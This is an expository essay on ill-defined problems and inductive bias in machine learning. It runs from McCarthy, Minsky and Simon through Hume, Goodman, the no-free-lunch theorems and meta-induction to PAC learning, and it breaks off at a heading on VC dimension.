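# Ill-defined problems and inductive bias: how machines generalise when data and goals leave the answer open

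## What makes a problem ill-defined, and what inductive bias is

An ill-defined problem is one whose starting point, permitted steps or test of success is not fully specified. Designing a house is the standard example. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner choose one generalisation over another that fits the same data equally well. The first idea comes from the artificial intelligence (AI) research and psychology of the 1950s to 1970s, and the second comes from machine learning, the study of programs that learn from examples. The ideas are related because in both cases the information given at the start does not determine the answer, so something else has to guide the choice.

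### A test for proposed solutions

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1956), in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, called a problem well-defined if it comes with "a test which can be applied to a proposed solution". The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps, but it may either reject a wrong one or run for ever. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the 1955 document that gave the field its name, contains the same idea and specifies that the testing is done "mechanically".

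A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can carry out any such test. McCarthy could therefore describe problem solving as running a function backwards. Given a function f that some machine computes and a target r, the task is to find an n for which f(n) = r. For example, it is easy to multiply 17 by 23 to get 391, and the problem is to recover the factors from 391. One blind method always finds a solution if one exists. It tries every candidate, running each for a few steps and returning to it later, so that a calculation that never ends doesn't keep it from testing the others. If no solution exists, the method never stops. It is also extremely slow, and McCarthy compared it to looking for a proof by "checking in some order all possible English essays".

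Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), adopted the definition and asked for "some systematic way to decide when a proposed solution is acceptable". Minsky remarked that all such problems are trivial in one sense, because exhaustive search will eventually solve them. However, the search can be impossibly large, with about 10^40 move choices for checkers and 10^120 for chess. Minsky also considered a comparator, which is weaker than a test because it only picks the better of any two attempts. A comparator alone does not define a goal, but if its choices are consistent (when A beats B and B beats C, A beats C), a machine can use it to do its best in the time available. This gains nothing over exhaustive search unless the space of attempts has some structure, so that success at one point is a reason to look at similar points. Inductive bias plays a similar role in prediction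 by making past cases relevant to new ones.

McCarthy knew that the definition left out some worthwhile problems, whose answers can be more or less satisfactory but which offer no way to decide whether a given answer could be better. In *Commentary on "The inversion ..."* (McCarthy, 1982), he recalled that the approach used no knowledge of the subject and had not seemed promising even in 1952, when he first wrote the original paper.

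Neither McCarthy nor Minsky explained what the excluded problems have in common. The psychologist Walter Reitman tried to, with the help of a musician, Marta Sánchez. *On fugues and functionalism* (2020), a talk on the history of their work, describes how around 1960 they recorded a composer thinking aloud at the piano while writing a fugue, a piece in which several voices imitate one theme. The transcript was 150 pages long. The only requirement at the start was that the result be a fugue, and the composer added the others while writing. At one point the composer tried an idea for a second melody and dropped it at once because it repeated the theme, which the composer had chosen earlier. Reitman called this accumulation of requirements "constraint proliferation". He could not fit it into the General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon that worked by reducing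 the differences between a current state and a goal.

Reitman sorted problems by how much the solver knows about the start, the goal and the steps between them (as described in Goel, 1992, *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*). In the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a digit, the solver knows all three. Someone writing a novel starts with incomplete information, an even vaguer goal and no list of permitted steps.

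### Simon's six criteria

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) complained that "ill structured", his term for ill-defined, was a leftover category, like "UFO", for whatever failed to be well structured. He therefore started by listing six criteria that people had proposed for a well structured problem. A problem is well structured to the extent that it meets them. Several of the criteria refer to a "problem space", a representation of the states and moves that a solver may go through or think about.

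| Criterion | Proving a theorem in logic | Playing chess | Designing a house |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it | Met, given a program that checks proofs | Met in principle; in practice only an approximate score | Not met at the outset |
| 2. A problem space that covers the start, the goal and every state the solver may reach or consider | Met only if the solver ignores everything except well-formed formulas | Same reservation | Not met |
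| 3. A problem space that covers every move, legal or merely worth considering | Met for legal moves only | Same reservation | Not met |
| 4. A problem space that covers any knowledge the solver can acquire about the problem | Not met on a literal reading | Same reservation | Not met |
| 5. For actions in the outside world, a representation that matches the laws of nature exactly | Met, since there is no outside world | Doubtful: calculated values only predict the real game | Not met |
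| 6. All of this with practicable amounts of computation and search | Usually met for single steps | Not met for finding the best move | Not met |

Designing a house meets none of the criteria for a well-defined problem, unless the architect just takes a standard plan off the shelf. The client provides only some needs and a budget. Nobody could list all the possible structures and materials; Simon's own attempt ranges from geodesic domes to ice and camel's hides. Architects discover some relevant facts late and almost by accident. They can also only partly predict the finished building from drawings and models. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked, though he didn't design them to.

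Theorem proving can be ill-defined even though checking a proof is mechanical. A person or a program may prove a theorem by reasoning about the logic from outside it, or by borrowing the plan of a similar proof. Requiring a complete list of such resources in advance rules out much of what makes hard theorems tractable, but letting the solver add resources along the way violates the fourth criterion.

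In chess, a best move exists mathematically, but no player can compute it. A program picks the move with the highest score, based on an estimate of how good the resulting position is, and that move may still lose. After the opponent replies, the player has a new problem. Chess is therefore well structured "in the small", over one move, but ill structured "in the large", over a game. Programs now play far better than any human, which they did not in 1973, but the argument still holds because they still choose moves by estimate.

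Simon concluded that no formal definition of a well structured problem is possible, because words like "practicable" compare a problem with the power of a solver, and the same task can be well structured for one machine but not for another. He also held, with what he called only slight exaggeration, that the world contains no well structured problems, and that problems become well structured only while someone prepares them for a solver. An architect designing a house does this piece by piece. Thinking about the house leads to the heating system, then to a target temperature and a choice of fuels, and the architect briefly has an ordinary calculation to do. Simon sketched a machine that works the same way, in which one component solves the current small problem while another keeps revising it with material from memory or the outside world. He saw no need for a new kind of mechanism.

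One could object that whoever structures the problem does the hard part of solving it. Simon and Newell answered that, if so, only the first puzzle of a given type would be hard, because the solver could reuse the structure for the next. Simon still granted that much of the effort goes into structuring.

Goel thought that the difference between the two kinds of problem was real. The rules of a puzzle define it, so someone who moves a rook diagonally is not playing chess. A client's wishes are negotiable, and the designers Goel studied tried to change the brief to suit what they already knew how to do. In transcripts of people thinking aloud, Goel also found that explicit deduction accounted for 1.3% of the designers' statements and 41% of the puzzle solvers'. These figures are weak evidence because they come from only five people, and the designers were professionals while the puzzle solvers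 were undergraduates. The point about negotiable rules does not depend on the figures, but it only distinguishes the two ends of a range. Simon had already accepted that there was a range, but denied that a sharp line divided it.

Visser (2006), in *Designing as Construction of Representations*, objected that professional designers restructure their problem throughout their work rather than in a preliminary stage. That seems right about designers, but it is less convincing as a criticism of Simon's 1973 paper, because the architect in that paper also restructures his problem throughout.

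Lynch, Ashley and colleagues (2009), in *Concepts, Structures, and Goals*, call a problem ill-defined when essential concepts, relations or criteria are unspecified, underspecified, open-textured or intractable, so that the solver has to "recharacterize" them. An open-textured concept has limits that nobody settled in advance. For example, a rule against vehicles in a park leaves it unclear whether a child's scooter counts. An intractable concept may be exactly defined but too hard to compute, like the best move in chess. The solver recharacterises a concept by replacing it with a workable version, and two solvers may well choose different versions. Lynch and colleagues regard "ill-defined" itself as open-textured, which agrees with Simon's view that the boundary between well-defined and ill-defined problems resists formal definition.

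### Three gaps

These definitions group together several things a problem can lack, three of which are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies.

Sometimes the data do not determine the answer. Suppose a couple wants to predict what their flat will sell for, using a list of recent sales in the street. They can check their guess against the sale price later, but many pricing rules fit the list and give different prices for this flat.

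In other cases the test of success is missing. Someone wants to choose one of forty holiday photographs to frame for a grandmother. More facts about the photographs would not help much, because nobody has said what would make one the right choice.

A problem can also be ill-defined because the space of possible solutions is missing. For example, a sofa will not fit up the stairs to the living room. Anyone can tell whether it has arrived undamaged, but there is no list of the ways to get it there. One person might think of unscrewing the legs, another of taking out a window and hiring a hoist.

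McCarthy's definition covers only the test, and Simon's second, third and fourth criteria cover the space. The flat shows why prediction needs separate treatment. Its test becomes available only after the sale, so the couple must commit to a price before they can check it. They cannot search exhaustively, trying every price and keeping the one that passes. Mathematicians use a related term, "ill-posed", which goes back to Jacques Hadamard, for problems that have no solution, more than one solution, or a solution that changes abruptly when the data change slightly.

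### Learning from examples

Suppose a visitor to a city has noted three taxi fares: 7 euros for 2 kilometres, 11 for 4 and 15 for 6. The visitor wants to predict the fare for 10 kilometres. In machine learning, each distance is an input and each fare is a label. The target function is the rule the taxi company uses. The three recorded trips are the training data, and the hypothesis class is the set of rules the learner can choose from. A loss measures how bad a prediction is, for instance by squaring the difference between the predicted and actual fares. The learner looks for a rule with a low loss on the training data. Later trips, which play no part in that choice, serve as test data. Generalisation is good performance on cases outside the training data, and the generalisation gap is the difference between the error on new cases and the error on the training data.

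The rule "3 euros plus 2 per kilometre" fits all three trips and gives 23 euros for the fourth. Suppose we add the term (x − 2)(x − 4)(x − 6)/16, where x is the distance. This term is zero at each recorded distance, so both rules have a training loss of zero, but at 10 kilometres it adds 12 euros and the prediction becomes 35. Almost everybody would say 23 because of their inductive bias, not because of the data. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, define inductive bias as structural assumptions about the data, which every step from seen to unseen cases needs because deductive logic forces no relation between the two kinds of case.

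A restriction bias excludes some hypotheses altogether. A learner that considers only straight lines will predict 23 euros and has no means of predicting 35. A preference bias keeps the hypotheses in play but ranks some above others. Such a learner might admit every polynomial and choose the one with the lowest value of

training loss + λ × complexity

where complexity is, say, the highest power of x in the rule, and λ is a positive number that sets how much accuracy on the training data the learner will give up for simplicity. On three trips the straight line wins, since both rules fit perfectly and the line is simpler. If 10 kilometres then turns out to cost 35 euros, trip after trip, the two learners part ways. The one with only lines is stuck with a bad compromise. The other switches to the curve as soon as the misfit outweighs the penalty. Many methods combine the two, with a hypothesis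 class that sets the outer limit and a penalty that ranks what lies inside.

Each approach has a drawback, as Ebtekar and colleagues explain. With a small hypothesis class, theory can guarantee that error on new cases will probably stay close to training error. But if the class contains nothing near the target function, the training error will itself be high, which is called underfitting. Ranking the members of a very large class avoids underfitting, but it cannot rule out overfitting (much higher error on new data than on the training data) unless the ranking happens to suit the problem. The no-free-lunch theorems make this limit precise.

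A bias can be implicit. Suppose a program tries its hypotheses in a fixed order and stops at the first one that fits the training data. The order is a preference bias, even if the programmer chose it for convenience, because many hypotheses fit the data and the order determines which one the program uses to make predictions. Order mattered much less in McCarthy's blind search, where any candidate that passed the test was a solution and a bad order only wasted time.

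### Formalising a problem

Formalising a problem means choosing mathematical objects to represent its parts, a test of success, and assumptions that let us prove a solution is good. For the taxi, the objects are functions from distances to fares, and the test is the squared error on later trips. If we assume that the company charges a fixed sum plus a fixed rate per kilometre, and that drivers charge exactly that, then two trips of different lengths are enough to predict every later fare correctly. The difference in fare divided by the difference in distance gives the rate, and subtracting the distance charge from either fare gives the fixed sum. This is a theorem, but its assumptions exclude a company with a night surcharge.

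Simon's remark about preparing problems for a solver also applies to machine learning. In early 2025, Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, listed what people supplied to the language models of the time, including the training data, the network's layers, the training task and the measures of progress. He described this in Simon's terms, though he counted chess as well structured, and warned that solving the simplified problem may not solve the full one. In Simon's own chess example, a program that maximises its score has solved a precisely defined approximation of chess, but it can still lose the real game.

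A proof about the formal problem therefore applies to the original only as far as the objects, the test and the assumptions match it, and the proof cannot show that they do. In the taxi example, whether the proof applies depends on whether the tariff really is a straight line. The three recorded trips cannot show whether it is, because the rule that charges 35 euros fits them too.

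## Why data alone cannot justify a prediction

The visitor with three taxi fares might defend the straight line by saying that fares have followed a straight line in other cities. In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what could justify this kind of inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, and concluded that no argument could. Computer scientists later proved related results, the "no-free-lunch" theorems, about learning algorithms.

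### Hume's bread and Goodman's emeralds

Bread has nourished us so far, and we expect the next loaf to do the same. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs Hume's argument, this expectation assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and there are only two ways to argue for that. Pure reasoning cannot establish it, because a loaf that looks the same but poisons us is logically possible. Experience cannot establish it either, because past regularity supports a claim about tomorrow only if we already assume that the future resembles the past. Hume thought the expectation comes from habit, and he did not want people to give it up.

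Some philosophers accept this circularity and allow a basic rule of inference to support itself. But absurd rules can support themselves too. One such rule is to expect the opposite of whatever has mostly happened. This rule has mostly failed, so anyone who follows it should expect it to succeed from now on.

In 1955 Nelson Goodman showed that Hume had left out part of the problem. Even if the future resembles the past, we still have to know in which respects. Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before some time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before t has been both green and grue. If we extend the first pattern, we predict that the next emerald examined after t will be green, but if we extend the second, we predict that it will be blue. We can't rule out "grue" because it mentions a time, since someone who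 grew up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" would need to mention t to define "green".

Formal learning theory studies which methods reach the truth in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* sets out its argument for "green", which does not treat "grue" as defective. Suppose either all emeralds are green, or they are grue for some unknown t. Someone who predicts green until a blue emerald turns up will end with the right generalisation in every case. Someone who always thinks the change is about to come will never settle on "all emeralds are green", even if it is true. But the argument depends on the list of possibilities, and other lists favour "grue". It also shows only that the method succeeds eventually, so it gives no reason to expect the next emerald to be green.

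### Counting the functions that fit

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made the problem precise for learning programs in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). Suppose a program learns a category from examples by starting with every possible category as a hypothesis and deleting those that the examples contradict. For any new item, each surviving hypothesis that includes it has a counterpart that differs only in excluding it. The counterpart also survives, because the examples contain no information about the new item. Half the surviving hypotheses therefore include the item and half exclude it, so a vote among them always ties and the program can classify only the items it has already seen.

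Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example using bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl and 256 ways to label them tasty or nasty. Someone tries six kinds and finds them all nasty. Four of the 256 labellings fit these results, and each untried kind is tasty in two of them and nasty in the other two. By this count, the six nasty bowls are no evidence about whether either untried kind is tasty.

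Ebtekar and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and the learner has seen the labels of m inputs. A function that fits these observations can take any of k values at each of the other n − m inputs, so k^(n−m) functions fit. Fixing the label of one unseen input leaves n − m − 1 inputs free, so k^(n−m−1) of the fitting functions give that input that label. This is a share of 1/k, whichever label is chosen. All the fitting functions produce the same data, so an algorithm that looks only at the data must make the same prediction for all of them, and it will be right for one in k.

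In one worked example, the inputs and labels are the numbers from 0 to 18, and arithmetic wraps round at 19 as hours do at 12. The learner observes f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must predict f(0). About 288 quintillion functions (19^16) fit these observations, and about 15 quintillion of them (19^15) give any one of the 19 possible values for f(0).

Most people would guess f(x) = x, which makes f(0) = 0. However, the data fit this cubic equally well:

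f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

As in the second taxi rule, the added term is zero at every observed input. At x = 0 it is −352, which equals 9 in this arithmetic because −352 + 19 × 19 = 9, so the cubic predicts f(0) = 9.

The size of the hypothesis class gives no reason to prefer the straight line to the cubic. The line belongs to a class of 19^2 = 361 straight lines, while the cubic belongs to a class of 19^4 = 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, and a class that large can fit almost anything. But the cubic multiplies out to x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, so it also belongs to the class of functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which has just 361 members. Each of the two small classes has exactly one member that passes through all three points, and with random labels each would have had a one in 19 chance of containing such a member.

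Ebtekar and colleagues copied the second class's first two terms from a cubic they had built to fit the data, which makes the class look rigged. Learning theory requires people to choose the class before they see the data, but somebody could have chosen this one in advance, and it would then have had the same guarantee as the class of lines. Preferring low-degree polynomials is not a safe general rule either. A function that equals 0 for inputs up to 9, and 10 for larger inputs, is easy to describe, but low-degree polynomials fit it very badly.

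### Learning from a uniform prior

A prior is the set of weights that a learner gives to hypotheses before seeing data. Bayes' rule adjusts those weights as data arrive. To avoid all bias, someone might give every function the same weight. Observations then eliminate the functions that do not fit, and the rest keep equal weights, so each label at an unseen input has probability k^(n−m−1) / k^(n−m) = 1/k. In the example, the probability that f(0) = 0 starts at 1/19 and is the same after three observations. It is still 1/19 after the learner has seen the other eighteen inputs, even if every label equals its input.

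A slight bias can change this. Suppose the learner reserves one millionth of the weight for f(x) = x and spreads the rest evenly. Each observation that fits f(x) = x divides the evenly spread part by 19 and leaves the reserved part unchanged. The probability of f(x) = x is about 0.7% after three observations, 71% after five and 98% after six. A learner who reserved the millionth for the cubic instead could never become confident of f(x) = x.

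Ebtekar and colleagues also consider a statistician who uses no prior, but picks a hypothesis at random from those that fit the data and tests it on new cases. Nearly all such hypotheses fail. If the statistician keeps drawing until one passes, its predictions are still random on every input outside the data and the test. Scientists do better because they choose which hypotheses to test instead of guessing at random, and that choice contains the inductive bias.

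### Why past success cannot supply the first bias

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument also applies to biases learned from experience, such as a preference for straight lines because they have fit well before. Suppose a learner faces N problems in a row and sees the entire target function after each one, which is more than a real learner would usually see. There are k^n possible functions, so we can number them. The history of problems is then a function from each problem's number to the number of its target function, and the earlier result applies to it, with N inputs and k^n labels. After m problems, each possible function is the next target in the same number of continuations, k^((N−m−1)n). So a visitor who knows the complete tariffs of nine cities, all of them straight lines, has no reason from counting alone to expect a straight line in the tenth.

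Adding a procedure for deciding which procedure to trust doesn't help because, as *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) points out, somebody has to choose that procedure too.

Natural selection has the same limit as learning from data, as Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate with a toy model. In an infinite population, each creature computes one function on the 19 numbers. Each day brings an input, and only creatures whose output equals that input survive. The first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained all functions in equal numbers, only one in 19 of the survivors will get a new input right on the fourth day, the same proportion as on the first. Selection changes the population in the same way that Bayes' rule changes a prior. The first microbes presumably knew very little, yet their descendants generalise well. Ebtekar and colleagues think real evolution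 could make progress because its starting population was uneven, since molecules form some simple computing mechanisms more readily than others.

Experience is still useful under this argument, because a learner that starts with some bias can improve it over many problems. But its initial bias must come from something other than experience.

### What Wolpert's theorems average over

If the input on the fourth day of the toy model had been 4 again, every creature would have survived by memory alone. The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert separates memory from generalisation by scoring a learner only on inputs outside its training data. He calls this score the off-training-set cost. *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021) reviews the theorems he proved about this cost in the 1990s.

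In these theorems, a learning algorithm is any rule that turns training data into a hypothesis. One theorem concerns the probability that an algorithm has a given loss on a given target function. If we add up these probabilities over all possible target functions, the total is the same for every algorithm. According to another theorem, if all target functions are equally probable, then for any particular set of training data, each possible loss is as probable for one algorithm as for any other.

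Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this with a person who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories and three mistakes in one history. This is true whether the rule always predicts "tasty", repeats yesterday's result or predicts the opposite of yesterday's result.

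The theorems hold when the loss just counts errors, but not for the squared error we used for taxi fares. If every number from 0 to 18 is equally likely, always answering 9 has an average squared error of 30, whereas always answering 0 has one of 111. This advantage comes from guessing the middle of the range and does not depend on the training data. *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (Schurz, 2023) describes weaker versions of the theorem for such graded predictions.

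Wolpert's best-known example is about cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between algorithms. Researchers hide part of the data, train each algorithm on the rest, and keep the one that predicts the hidden part best. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one that predicts it worst. The two methods perform equally well when averaged over all target functions.

So there must be cases in which choosing the worst performer is better, and a shuffled pack of cards is one. Suppose the first ten cards are seven red and three black, and our two rules are "predict the more common colour so far" and "predict the less common colour so far". If we hide each of the ten cards in turn, the first rule gets seven right and the second gets three. Cross-validation therefore selects the first rule, which predicts red from here on. But the remaining 42 cards are 23 black and 19 red, so anti-cross-validation,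 which selects the second rule, would have done better.

Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem for search in 1997. Every search method performs equally well when averaged over all the functions one might want to optimise. The theorem is a formal version of Minsky's remark that comparing attempts doesn't help unless the space of attempts has some structure.

### Objections to the uniform average

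Critics quickly objected to treating all target functions as equally probable. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald recount, R. Bharat Rao and colleagues argued in 1995 that learning is by definition impossible in such a world. Each unseen label is a coin toss, whatever the learner has seen, so it is not surprising that all algorithms perform equally well.

A uniform prior is also less neutral than it sounds, because its predictions depend on what it is uniform over. Suppose the oatmeal has been tasty three days running. If all sequences of days are equally probable, the chance of a tasty fourth day is 1/2. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace instead spread probability evenly over the possible proportions of successes, which gives a chance of (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 4/5. Only Laplace's prior allows learning from the earlier days.

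Wolpert replies that he never assumed the world to be uniform, and uses the average to compare how often one algorithm beats another. In his view, objecting that the real distribution is uneven is not enough, because this does not tell us which algorithm to use. He also averages over all priors instead of target functions. The algorithms tie again, in the sense that, loosely speaking, as many priors favour algorithm A over B as favour B over A. Wolpert calls this the main message of the theorems.

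Schurz answers that an even average over priors is just a uniform prior over priors. His example is an event whose chance is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, which makes its expected chance 1/2. The example is poorly chosen because this is Laplace's prior, which does allow learning from later outcomes. But his conclusion is correct for Wolpert's theorem, because Wolpert averages over all priors on complete target functions, and by symmetry each function gets the same average weight.

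Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert misplaces the burden of proof. He asks the users of an algorithm to show that the true distribution suits it, but he has not justified his own even weighting or explained what it means for the universe to assign probabilities to learning problems. They propose a weaker statement that needs no average. For any algorithm that takes only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well.

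A textbook version of the no-free-lunch theorem, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, counts errors on all inputs, including those the learner has seen. If the training data cover at most half the inputs, then for every learner there is a two-label task on which its expected error is at least a quarter, although another learner makes no errors on it. At least half the inputs are unseen, and for some target function the learner does no better than a coin toss on them, so on average it gets at least a quarter of all inputs wrong.

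The weaker statement allows some algorithms to be better than others. Gordon Belot, in work that Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss, proved that in several kinds of sequence prediction, for every computable method there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and some more, so no method is best. This conflicts with the slogan that all algorithms are equivalent, but every algorithm still fails in some situations that another can handle. The case for inductive bias requires only this, so it holds even if we reject the uniform average.

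### Justification relative to a model

Textbooks nevertheless contain proofs that choosing the hypothesis with the lowest training error is sensible and that choosing the one with the highest is not. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain how this can be consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems, which treat an algorithm as a function of the data alone. Many standard algorithms also need the user to supply a model, which may be a hypothesis class or a prior, and which contains the bias. For a suitable class, choosing the member with the lowest training error is guaranteed to probably do almost as well as choosing the best member, given enough data, while choosing the one with the highest has no such guarantee. We can therefore justify choosing the lowest training error without justifying any particular class.

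*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise argues that a justification relative to a model is possible but an absolute justification of the model is not. In the 19-number example, the rule predicts 0 if we give it the class of lines and 9 if we give it the other class of 361 functions. Its guarantee is equally good in both cases, but like the proof about taxi fares, that guarantee cannot show that its assumptions suit the problem.

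Sterkenburg and Grünwald also question whether induction needs one general principle about the uniformity of nature. Perhaps each inference depends on a specific assumption, for instance that taxi companies charge by distance. That assumption then needs support from another inference, which has its own assumption. This replaces Hume's circle with a regress, and philosophers disagree about whether that is an improvement.

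### Wolpert and Schurz on meta-induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has tried to answer Hume more directly. In *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction* (2016), he calls the no-free-lunch theorem "a radicalized version of Hume's induction skepticism". He proposes applying induction to prediction methods rather than to events. A meta-inductivist tracks how well every available method has predicted so far and combines their forecasts according to that past success.

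Copying whichever forecaster is currently ahead can fail every time, even when each forecaster is right half the time. For example, if Ben is right on odd days and Ann on even days, a copier who follows Ann whenever they are level will always be wrong. On the first day the copier follows Ann, but Ben is right. On the second day the copier follows Ben, who is now ahead, but Ann is right. They are then level again, and the pattern repeats. Schurz's method avoids this by taking a weighted average of the forecasts, with more weight for methods that have outperformed the average itself. With a finite number of methods, its success rate approaches that of the best one in the long run for every possible sequence of events, and the proof assumes nothing about probabilities. Schurz then observes that ordinary induction has so far predicted much better than its rivals, and concludes that we are justified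 in favouring it.

Wolpert and Schurz agree that this does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, although it seems to. The theorems compare two methods' average results, each taken separately. Schurz's guarantee concerns how far one method can fall behind another on the same sequence. A method can lose narrowly on many sequences and win by a wide margin on a few, so two methods can have equal averages but very different worst shortfalls.

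Wolpert and Schurz disagree about whether this is a reason to use the method. Wolpert thinks it is not one on the usual Bayesian account of rational choice, which considers only expected loss. He adds that scientists compare few theories and revise them rarely, so a guarantee for constant rescoring does little to justify what they do. Schurz replies that the uniform prior gives zero probability to the uncountably many infinite sequences in which meta-induction outperforms inferior methods, and that these are the only worlds where intelligent prediction can succeed. His method does slightly worse than the best available one in the short run, but he considers this acceptable in return for doing well in regular environments and avoiding heavy losses in irregular ones.

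Wolpert also observes that for any such method there are priors under which the method fails and its "anti" version succeeds. Schurz accepts this, but his guarantee covers only methods whose forecasts are available to the meta-inductivist. Once the anti-method's forecasts are available, meta-induction will eventually perform as well as the anti-method wherever the anti-method is the best.

Schurz's reply seems sound, but it also shows how limited the guarantee is. The list of available methods plays much the same role as the hypothesis class does for Sterkenburg and Grünwald. If every method on the list is poor, the combination may be poor too. There is also a gap in the last step of his argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. The theorem supports following meta-induction, which amounts to following ordinary induction only while ordinary induction has nearly all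 the weight.

### What the theorems do not show

Wolpert was studying what one can prove without assumptions about the target function. In a 1996 passage that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, he wrote that he was not claiming "that all algorithms are equivalent in practice, in the real world". The theorems apply only to rules that fix a conclusion for every possible set of data, so they do not cover informal judgement or a person who brings in knowledge from elsewhere. They also take the loss as given, although a similar result exists for inferring people's preferences from their behaviour.

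They also do not rule out a learner that is broadly useful in our world. Consider black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels, of which there are 2^100, or about 10^30. Most ways of sorting them into two groups have no pattern that would allow a shorter description, so specifying one would take a table with an entry for almost every picture. Nobody will ever set a problem like that, so a learner could fail on nearly all possible problems and still do well on every one that people actually meet.

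*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes the related point that our world is "massively structured" and that learners do well by exploiting structure in general. We know about this structure only from experience, so the point does not refute Hume, but it answers anyone who takes the theorems to prove that general learning is impossible. The theorems require a learner to have a bias, though it can be broad, such as the preference for short computer programs that Ebtekar and colleagues favour.

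## How learning theory turns learning from examples into a well-posed problem

In 1902 the mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced three conditions for a well-posed problem. A solution must exist for any data, it must be unique, and it must change continuously with the data.

Predicting taxi fares can fail all three conditions. If the visitor pays 11 euros for one 4-kilometre trip and 12 for another, no function of distance fits both. Even if the fares are consistent, too many functions fit them. The curve that predicted 35 euros for 10 kilometres was the straight line plus a term that is zero at every recorded distance, and we can rescale that term to predict any fare for 10 kilometres. The same construction works for any finite set of points, so uniqueness always fails unless we add an assumption.

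The third problem remains even if the visitor assumes a straight line. Suppose the only recorded trips are 4 kilometres for 11 euros and 4.1 kilometres for 11.20. The line through them predicts 23 euros for 10 kilometres. If the second driver rounds the fare up to 11.30, the prediction jumps to 29. The prediction still changes continuously with the fare, but very steeply. *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (Bednarski and Roith, 2025) gives an example in which continuity fails, the calculation of a derivative. For a car, this means calculating its speed from a record of the distance travelled. A ripple of height δ in the record, repeating k times per unit of time, changes the calculated speed by up to 2πkδ, so however small the ripple is, a high enough k makes the error as large as we like.

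Learning theory makes learning from examples a well-posed problem by adding assumptions, which are forms of inductive bias. A learner can restrict the hypothesis class, penalise some hypotheses, weight hypotheses unequally, or learn one of these choices from related tasks.

### Restricting the class

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a standard that is weaker than finding the one right answer. In "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, the learner sees training examples drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution, and new cases come from the same distribution. The true error of a hypothesis is the probability that it gets a new case wrong. A learner PAC-learns a hypothesis class if, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, there is a number of examples that gives it at least a 1 − δ probability of finding a hypothesis with a true error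 of at most ε. The same number must be enough for every distribution and every target function in the class. Valiant also limited the learner's computing time.

For example, a bank's loan form has 20 yes-or-no questions, and a program must learn from past decisions which applications a clerk approves. Suppose we know that the clerk uses a conjunction, which is a list of required answers such as "employed, and no earlier default". A conjunction can require a yes to a question, require a no, or ignore the question, so there are 3^20 conjunctions, about 3.5 billion. The program can start with all 40 possible requirements and delete every requirement that some approved application fails to meet. The clerk's real requirements are never deleted, so the remaining list also rejects every application the clerk rejected.

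To find how many decisions the program needs, call a hypothesis bad if its true error is more than ε. A bad hypothesis agrees with a random decision with probability at most 1 − ε. It agrees with m independent decisions with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). If the class H has |H| members, the probability that any bad one fits all the data is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

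m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound for conjunctions is (21.97 + 3.00)/0.1, or about 250 decisions. That is fewer than one in 4,000 of the 2^20 possible applications. Several conjunctions may still fit the data, but a unique solution is not needed, because with 95% probability every conjunction that fits is wrong about at most 10% of new applications. Any two of them then disagree on at most 20%.

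Now suppose the program allows every Boolean function, meaning every way of sorting the applications into approved and rejected. There are 2^1,048,576 of these, and the formula gives a sufficient sample of about 7.3 million decisions, more than the number of possible applications. Fewer may be enough, but the true requirement is still huge. If the clerk's decisions follow no pattern, the program can only guess about applications it has not seen, and it gets half of them wrong. If all applications are equally likely, it must see 80% of them to bring its expected error down to 10%. That takes about 1.7 million random draws, because many draws repeat earlier ones.

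The guarantee for conjunctions depends on two assumptions that the data do not establish. The first, realisability, is that the clerk's rule is in the class. The second is that new applications come from the same distribution as the old ones, which Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, call a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. If the bank starts advertising to students, the guarantee based on the 250 old decisions no longer covers the new applicants.

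### Uniform convergence and VC dimension

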